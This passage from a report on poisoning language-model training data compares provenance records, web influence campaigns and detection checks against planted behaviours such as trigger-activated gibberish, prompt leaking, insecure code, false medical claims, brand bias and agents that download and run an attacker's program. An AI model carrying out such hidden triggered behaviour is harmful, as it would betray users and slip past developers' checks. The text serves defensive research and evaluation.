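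Graf and colleagues, who measured how many planted comments survive Olmo 3's filters, suggest three ways to use information about where web text came from and who has handled it, but they did not test any of them.

One option is to separate comments from the rest of the page, then either delete them or filter them more strictly. This would address the weakness of quality filters that score only whole pages. Comments appear on only 3.4% of pages, so deleting them would remove little text from most websites. Forums are harder because users write nearly everything on them.

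Another suggestion is to give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, which make up about 0.8% of the web pages the team sampled. Halving their weight would halve the expected amount of poison from these pages, but an attacker could offset this by planting twice as much.

The same information may be more useful for deciding where to search. In the earlier worked example, a developer used a detector to search 260 million documents for 250 poisoned ones. Suppose all 250 are on pages that allow anonymous posting, and the developer runs the detector only on those pages.

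| | Whole corpus | Pages open to anonymous posting |
|---|---|---|
| Documents checked | 260 million | 2.1 million |
| Poisoned and flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean and flagged | About 260,000 | About 2,100 |
| Precision | 0.09% | About 10% |
| Time to read all flags, at a minute each | About 4,340 hours | About 38 hours |

One person could read these flags in a working week, because the poison is 125 times more concentrated in the documents the detector checks. This calculation assumes the developer has correctly guessed how the attacker got the poison into the data. If the poison is on the attacker's own website, this search will find none of it.

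The last suggestion is to compare snapshots of the same page over time and treat pages with new user text as riskier. This would flag many harmless pages, because active pages gain comments all the time, and it wouldn't work for new pages, which have no earlier version. The comparison would also have to come before fuzzy deduplication, which in Olmo 3's pipeline keeps only the latest of a set of near-identical pages. A developer could keep the oldest copy instead, which would exclude later additions but train the model on more outdated text.

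Website owners can also reduce the risk by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating comments. Graf and colleagues point out that a few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of the pages with comments, so changes by those platforms could protect many sites.

### Who wrote the fine-tuning examples

Records are much easier to keep for fine-tuning data because the developer usually commissions or selects the examples. But NIST notes that developers may deliberately collect instruction data and human feedback from large numbers of people.

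A useful record lists each example's contributor, date, reviewer and any later changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, in which anyone who revises the data signs the revision. Training software should check the log's certificate before each run and stop if the check fails. The log mainly protects data already in the organization's custody, because an employee who altered approved examples would leave a trace.

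Provenance records also make review more efficient. Suppose 50 workers write 200 examples each, and one of them writes all 100 poisoned examples in the set. If reviewers read 250 examples at random and recognise all the poison they see, they have about an 8% chance of finding none. If they instead read five examples from each worker, the chance falls to about 3%. Once they confirm one poisoned example, they can read everything by that worker in a little over three hours, at one minute per example. Reading the whole set would take 167 hours.

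Grouping examples by worker is less useful if an attacker uses several accounts. Detailed records can also expose workers' identities, but a contractor can keep the names and give the developer a code for each worker, which is enough to group the examples.

The guidance also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier who had never looked for poison could honestly sign it. A certificate would be more informative if it included the supplier's detection method and its measured detection and false alarm rates. The guidance does call for something similar from developers of large general-purpose models, an account of their filtering methods with evidence that they work.

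Its advice to outnumber the poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks wrong for some attacks. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean examples hardly weakened the backdoor they had planted.

Provenance is harder to check on public dataset hubs, such as Hugging Face, because anyone with an account can upload a dataset, and many of the datasets combine parts of earlier ones. The hub keeps a history of changes, so a developer can choose one version and confirm that every later download matches it. However, the account name may reveal little about who wrote the examples. A developer who combines several collections should at least label each example with its source and version. If one collection turns out to contain poisoned examples, the developer can remove that collection and retrain.

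### Examples written by a model

When a model writes the examples, its own training is part of their provenance. For example, a second model trained on responses from the poisoned model that advertised Gibble learned to advertise it too. A record of the second model's data would show only responses from a model that someone had poisoned earlier, with no human attacker or tampering.

The record for model-generated data should give the exact version of the model, the prompts, and any documents that the model rewrote. Alpaca's data can be traced only as far as an OpenAI model whose training data is not public. When one model's output is used to train another, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises developers to track the training data behind each model and to be cautious about any model whose maker gives no assurances. A developer who wants a complete record would have to use a model with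 published training data, such as Olmo 3, which may be weaker than the best commercial models.

### Attempts to feed bad data to crawlers

People are already trying to influence AI systems through the web, for political, commercial and anti-AI reasons. Most of the effects reported so far are on search. Many chatbots look up web pages when a user asks a question and base their answer on what they find, so a false page can change an answer within hours, without any further training of the model.

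In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because that is much too little time for a company to train and release a new model.

The same explanation fits a case from Reddit. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, describes a forum for data poisoning that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. After a coordinated effort, an AI summary on DuckDuckGo briefly included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies, which appears to have since been corrected. Reddit says that recent improvements to its defences have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but this figure does not include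 those they missed.

Companies have tried something similar to sell products. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum say sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there to get into chatbots' answers.

A larger political campaign became public in October 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that the security firm VisionHeight had found fake local news sites aimed at elections in at least 14 US states. The sites explicitly allow the major AI companies' crawlers and repeat hundreds of similar statements about which candidate is better. The search-based chatbot Perplexity cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. Nobody has shown that the sites have affected a model's weights, and VisionHeight has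 not identified who runs them.

The sites also cite each other, which weakens one of the official recommendations. Carlini and colleagues and the Australian Cyber Security Centre both suggest trusting web content only if many websites agree on it. That makes poisoning harder, but an attacker who runs dozens of sites can make them all agree. A developer would need to trace the sites' origins to know whether they are independent.

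Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, openly targets AI training. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as a source of faulty code that website owners can serve to crawlers. Its organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they consider them a threat to humanity, and a person involved told *The Register* that its members work for major US AI companies. Landymore doubted that many sites would join or that developers would have trouble filtering out the data. Zhang and colleagues later found output from a service of this kind in Common Crawl, but that does not show that it damaged any model.

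### Evidence from a trained model

The best evidence on trained weights comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The researchers searched Common Crawl for material from state-linked influence campaigns. They then gave the opening sentence of some articles to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and checked whether it could write the rest. They used the base model, without web search, so anything it reproduced had to come from its weights.

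| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT about US-Ukrainian "biolabs" | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Sites from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with its text | Almost word for word |
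| Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, in English | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test properly |

The RT result shows that a false story reached the weights of a major model. The researchers did not test whether the model would repeat the story as fact when someone asked about biolabs. RT also publishes for human readers, so the article may not be poison in the strict sense.

The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's articles is harder to interpret. DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates, filters its data and scores it for quality, which may have kept the articles out. But since models mostly memorise repeated text, the articles could also have been in the training data without this test detecting them. Glassbridge failed because its article text, like most web adverts, loads through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run.

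DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. They might, since their number in Common Crawl has grown from only 37 a year earlier, but the evidence doesn't support that much certainty. If Olmo 3's filters kept one in 80 of these pages, as they do on average, about 500 would remain.

Pravda is also the kind of poison that provenance checks catch best. Researchers have already identified its websites, so a developer can block their addresses and remove all 40,000 pages without reading any. The same blocklist takes effect immediately in search, but it doesn't help a model that has already trained on the pages.

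It is hard to know how many developers check where their data came from. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its pipeline for Olmo 3, which includes blocklists of web addresses, but most commercial developers reveal much less. General statements about filtering, such as Meta's, don't show how much deliberate poison the filters catch.

### The cost of trusting only known sources

A developer could go further and train only on approved sources, but the corpus would be much smaller. Without web pages, only about 1.4 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would remain, mostly academic papers and code. Adding back Wikipedia would hardly help, because it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The remaining data would contain far less everyday conversation, local news and practical advice. Carlini and colleagues also cite a warning that careless filtering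 can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

The loss would be worse in languages with few established sources. Graf and colleagues think these languages are especially exposed to poisoning, because it takes less planted text to make up a large share of what is online. Falling back on Wikipedia may not solve the problem. Non-English datasets often rely on it more heavily than English ones do, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that 22 of the non-English editions were easier to poison than the English one.

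Approved websites can also change owners. If a list of trusted websites contains only their addresses, someone who buys an expired address will be trusted too. The list would need to record the period for which the developer trusts each site, and the developer would have to check crawl dates against that period.

Strict provenance rules are more affordable for a small fine-tuning set. If 1,000 of 10,000 machine-written examples have no record of origin, replacing them would cost about $10 at Alpaca's prices. The replacements would have a known origin, but that origin might be a commercial model whose training data is secret.

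## Which planted behaviours each check can catch

A developer who blocks a suspect website or contributor removes the poison from that source, whatever behaviour it was meant to plant. Most other checks catch some planted behaviours and miss others. A reviewer can spot nonsense in a single example but may have to compare thousands of examples to notice a slant, and some behaviours appear only in the trained model.

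Poison in the pretraining corpus can affect users only if the planted behaviour outlasts post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through clean fine-tuning and preference training. They poisoned separate models to produce gibberish on cue, comply with harmful requests on cue, repeat confidential instructions on cue, or make false or slanted comparisons. Every behaviour except harmful compliance measurably outlasted the clean training.

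### Gibberish on cue

Poison that teaches a model to write gibberish usually contains gibberish, so it is the easiest kind to see in a single example. Anyone reading a fine-tuning set would notice a response made of random characters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues think a perplexity filter may detect this poison in a web corpus, although they did not test one. The filter would also discard some clean pages, such as parts lists and tables of figures, but most developers could accept that loss. Rewriting the corpus also works. In tests by Graf and colleagues, only about 1% of the planted gibberish survived.

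Whole-page scores can miss an unreadable passage in a long, well-written page, but scoring each paragraph separately should fix this. It would take little extra compute, because the filter would still process about the same number of tokens.

After training, the behaviour is invisible unless someone supplies the trigger. The poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, even after post-training, but otherwise produced no more gibberish than clean models. The attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion. This is roughly in line with the later result from Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

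Poison that makes a model repeat its instructions is nearly as easy to recognise. An attacker with the trigger could then read any confidential information a company had put in those instructions. After post-training, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text than clean models did under a hand-written attack. A program can easily find text that repeats a whole passage, and rewriting removed 99% of similar poison in tests by Graf and colleagues. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who expect this poison to get past most filters because it is ordinary English, may therefore be too pessimistic.

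### Harmful compliance on cue

Any reviewer or language-model judge can apply a rule against responses that explain how to commit a crime. Detection is still uneven, and a small judge and auditing agents both missed a good deal in the experiments described earlier.

Harmful content stands out less on the web, where crime novels, news reports and safety manuals also describe dangerous acts. Zhang, Rando and colleagues think toxicity filters might detect some of the poison, but developers do not apply them everywhere. For example, the developers of the original OLMo models did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

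Safety training may remove the behaviour even if the filters miss the poison. After post-training, the team found no consistent evidence that the trigger made the poisoned models less safe than clean ones. However, the trigger often made responses break down into incoherent text. A developer who only counted unsafe answers would have missed this change, though it was obvious from reading the answers.

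This is weak evidence that safety training works in general. Earlier research on "sleeper agents" found that safety training did not remove backdoors fine-tuned into a finished model. Zhang and Rando's team also suggests that its models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour, since the models were trained on only about 5% of the data for a full OLMo run. Larger models with more training might learn and keep it.

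Poison in the fine-tuning set is a more direct threat, because it can train the model to comply while the developer is training it to refuse. Searching for the trigger sometimes works, as in the ToxScreen benchmark, where the trigger was already on the list of candidates. Many of the benchmark's backdoored models also became easy to jailbreak with unrelated strings. Hughes and colleagues consider this a useful warning sign even when nobody can recover the trigger.

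### Insecure code

A program with a security hole usually still runs, so a reviewer may miss it. Software that scans for known kinds of security hole could flag some examples, but a flag on one program does not show whether someone planted the hole.

The whole dataset may contain better evidence, because a backdoor requires the security holes to appear with the trigger and mostly not without it. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 5,000 coding examples, 50 of them poisoned. A scanner flags 250 programs, including all the poisoned ones. The trigger phrase appears in the 50 poisoned prompts and in 20 of the 4,750 prompts whose programs passed the scan. That is 20% of the flagged examples and 0.4% of the rest. A word-frequency test like the one used on film reviews could detect the phrase from this difference.

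If the scanner recognised only ten of the 50 poisoned programs, the phrase would be less than four times as common among the flagged examples, and many harmless words would score just as high. The idea of using a scanner this way is inferred from how the word-frequency test works.

Microsoft's trigger scanner, which tests trained models, detected five of six models that researchers had trained to write insecure code. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned that pretraining poison could make a model write subtle security holes tailored to each program, but they planted only a fixed command. It is not yet known whether a model would still write such tailored holes after post-training.

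### False claims

A false claim can be clear and well written, and recognising it requires knowledge of the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small share of The Pile, a public pretraining dataset, with medical misinformation. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. Harmful completions increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, and Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 poisoned articles were used. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual tests for medical models.

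The team's defence uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease that it may treat. The check screens what a model writes, not the data it trains on. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and puts each one in the form "concept, relationship, concept".
2. A small language model finds the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
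3. The software looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. If it is missing, the software treats the claim as false.
4. For negative claims, the software reverses the verdict. The graph has no entry linking aspirin to the treatment of haemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that aspirin does not treat it counts as true.

The check in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. According to the paper's supplement, 80.3% of the check's flags were correct, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. NYU Langone, the team's own institution, says the check works in near-real time.

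Together, these figures reveal a high false alarm rate. Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 0.081*h* of all passages and wrongly flagged

0.919*h* × (1/0.803 − 1) = 0.225*h*.

These errors add up to 21.9% of the passages, so *h* must be about 0.71. False alarms then make up about 16% of all passages. Since 29% of the passages were harmless, the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

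The precision is therefore high largely because most passages in the test were harmful. If only 5% of a medical chatbot's answers were harmful, the check would flag more than half of its answers, and about 92% of those flags would be wrong.

Gaps in the graph probably cause many of the false alarms. The graph contains 416,302 relationships among 21,706 concepts, and the check treats a true claim outside it as false. The team also tested the check with a medical database that has far fewer of the relevant relationships. By the same calculation, the check then caught 94.5% of the harmful passages but wrongly flagged about 92% of the harmless ones.

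The same check would be a poor filter for training data unless its false alarm rate fell far below 56%. At that rate, it would flag about 5,600 examples in a clean medical fine-tuning set of 10,000. Filtering a web corpus would also require running a large model on every document to extract its claims. Both points are inferences, because Alber and colleagues tested the check only on model outputs.

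Several common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm in poisoned models. The team told a model to follow the medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 clean medical questions and answers. According to the supplement, these models had not learned to follow instructions, so a finished chatbot might respond better to the remedies. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues used full post-training, and one of their poisoned 7-billion-parameter models still answered that Texas is smaller than California.

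In fields like medicine, checking where text came from may help more than reading it. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, though a significant number come from Common Crawl. A developer could drop unmoderated web pages about medicine and still keep most of the medical text. They would still need to choose the trusted sources carefully. The supplement classifies Wikipedia as "stable", although it also mentions the risk of well-timed edits.

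### Favouring a person or brand

Examples can plant a preference without stating anything false, so even an expert may find no fault in any one of them. This is why a language-model judge gave the advertisements for Gibble low bias scores. An unfamiliar name like Gibble may stand out in a list of the dataset's most frequent names, but a famous company's name would not, because it also appears in many clean examples.

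An auditor can easily measure a preference in a trained model if they know which preference to test for. Zhang, Rando and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to opposite answers, such as whether one brand of printer is more reliable than another. Their poisoned models still consistently favoured the attacker's choice after post-training. But in tests by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed most of the preference from the largest model.

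It is unclear why the results differ. The teams used different post-training data, and the models in the first study were up to five times larger. The evidence that preferences can persist seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they fade, because the first study covered 50 pairs of products, while Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies.

An auditor who does not know the attacker's choice could test many pairs of companies. A list of 100 companies makes 4,950 pairs, and asking 20 questions about each would take 99,000 questions, a feasible number for a developer. But the answers would be hard to interpret. Suppose the auditor investigates every pair for which the model favours the same company at least 15 times out of 20. Even if the model had no preferences, about 200 pairs would qualify by chance. Real differences between companies would add many more.

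For a fine-tuned model, the auditor can compare these answers with the base model's and investigate only the preferences that changed. For a newly pretrained model, the developer could compare against an older model trained on different data, but some preferences would differ even without poisoning.

### Harmful agent actions described in ordinary prose

Zhang and Rando's team studied only what models write. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues extended this work to agents, which can act on a user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into a command-line agent. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program in response to a trigger.

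The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agents produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, and the rate for single attempts. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path.

| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
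| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even in single attempts, the file path worked about half the time on the largest models. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied widely. With the file path, the three models with 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Clean post-training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. In the largest models, the rate for the file path was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, however, two of the three largest models produced the command for fewer than 5% of the triggered prompts, apparently because they had not yet learned the format agents use. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the rate rose above 80% in all three. A developer who finds nothing in a pretrained model should test it again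 after post-training.

Ordinary tests, including tests of command-line skill after post-training, did not reveal the backdoor at any stage. Without the trigger, the rare-string test prompts produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses. Even an auditor who discovered a file path that triggered the backdoor might not find the poison by searching the data for that path, because paths that were absent from the poisoned documents worked just as well.

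The backdoor was much weaker with less poison, and in the single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, unlike the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a clear effect of size only when the planted behaviour was repeating instructions. There seems to be no single rule for how model size affects persistence, and results for one objective may not predict results for another.

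Hu and colleagues expect filters to struggle with this poison because there is so little of it and because it reads like ordinary technical writing, without the odd strings or layouts that a filter could match. They did not test this, but their argument is convincing for quality classifiers, which mostly measure style.

The argument is less convincing for a check on the command itself, because the harmful command in these experiments always used the same web address. A developer could list every address from which the corpus tells readers to download and run programs, then look for an unfamiliar one that recurs on unrelated pages. Popular software would add many legitimate addresses to the list, but the developer could compare these with the official sites. This is an inference, and the list would not help against harmful actions that vary from case to case.

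The team's preferred defence is to check each command before the agent runs it. A developer can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky operations. Like the medical knowledge graph, these measures screen what the model produces, so they can work even if nobody has found the poison or the trigger.

### A preference with no visible trace

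Some poisoned data has no fault in any single example and no pattern across the dataset that existing filters can find. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, filters that fully caught a standard backdoor flagged less than 6% of a dataset poisoned to instil a covert preference. The effect of that poison depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned.

Questioning the trained model was more effective. When the team asked one poisoned model directly about its favourite things, a language-model judge found something odd in every evaluation, but it did the same in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the planted preference appeared only with a trigger. Direct questions are worth asking, but a normal answer is weak evidence that the data was clean.

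Because the strength of a covert preference is linked to the percentage of poisoned examples, a developer should be able to weaken it without finding the poison. They could reduce the poisoned share by limiting how much of a fine-tuning set comes from any one source, or by adding more examples from trusted sources. That this would weaken a covert preference is also an inference, and nobody has established how small a share would be safe. The same steps would do little against the simple backdoors that need only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

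### The objectives and checks compared

In the tables below, "untested" means that none of the named teams ran that kind of check against that objective. "Inference" marks a judgement based on related evidence. The tables leave out provenance checks, which work the same way for every objective.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers could fill some of the gaps by planting harmless backdoors at known rates in their own large training runs, then measuring which ones persist and which their checks detect. This would test the checks on realistic amounts of data, and the developers would know exactly which documents to count as poisoned.

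For fine-tuning sets:

| Objective | Reading and judges | Outlier tests | Tests of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on cue | Caught: inference, since the response is unreadable | Untested, though high perplexity should expose it | Untested |
| Harmful compliance on cue | Sometimes caught: Lamerton and Roger; Egler and colleagues | Untested | Sometimes caught: Hughes and colleagues, with the trigger on the candidate list |
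| Insecure code | Sometimes caught: inference from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | Sometimes caught: inference from Le and colleagues | Sometimes caught: Bullwinkel and colleagues, five of six models |
| False claims | Untested, and likely to depend on the reader's knowledge | Untested | Sometimes caught: Thota and Nilizadeh, in summaries |
| Favouring a person or brand | Missed: Chaudhari and colleagues | Missed: Chaudhari and colleagues, using perplexity | Sometimes caught: inference from Sun and colleagues |
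| Harmful agent actions | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Preference with no visible trace | Missed: Draganov and colleagues | Missed: Draganov and colleagues | Sometimes caught: Draganov and colleagues, by direct questions |

For pretraining corpora:

| Objective | Quality filters | Rewriting the text | Tests of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on cue | Sometimes caught: inference from Bouaziz and colleagues | Caught: Graf and colleagues | Missed without the trigger: Zhang, Rando and colleagues |
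| Harmful compliance on cue | Untested, though toxicity filters may catch some | Sometimes caught: Graf and colleagues, who found that most triggers disappeared but most harmful answers remained | Untested, because the behaviour did not outlast post-training |
| Insecure code | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| False claims | Missed: inference from Graf and colleagues, whose filters removed clean pages about as often | Sometimes caught: inference from Graf and colleagues | Missed by standard tests, but caught in 91.9% of harmful outputs by a knowledge graph: Alber and colleagues |
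| Favouring a person or brand | Missed: Graf and colleagues | Sometimes caught: Graf and colleagues, who found that about a third of claims disappeared | Sometimes caught: inference from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, if the auditor asks about the right pair |
| Harmful agent actions | Untested, though Hu and colleagues expect filters to struggle | Untested | Missed without the trigger: Hu and colleagues |
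| Preference with no visible trace | Untested | Untested | Untested |
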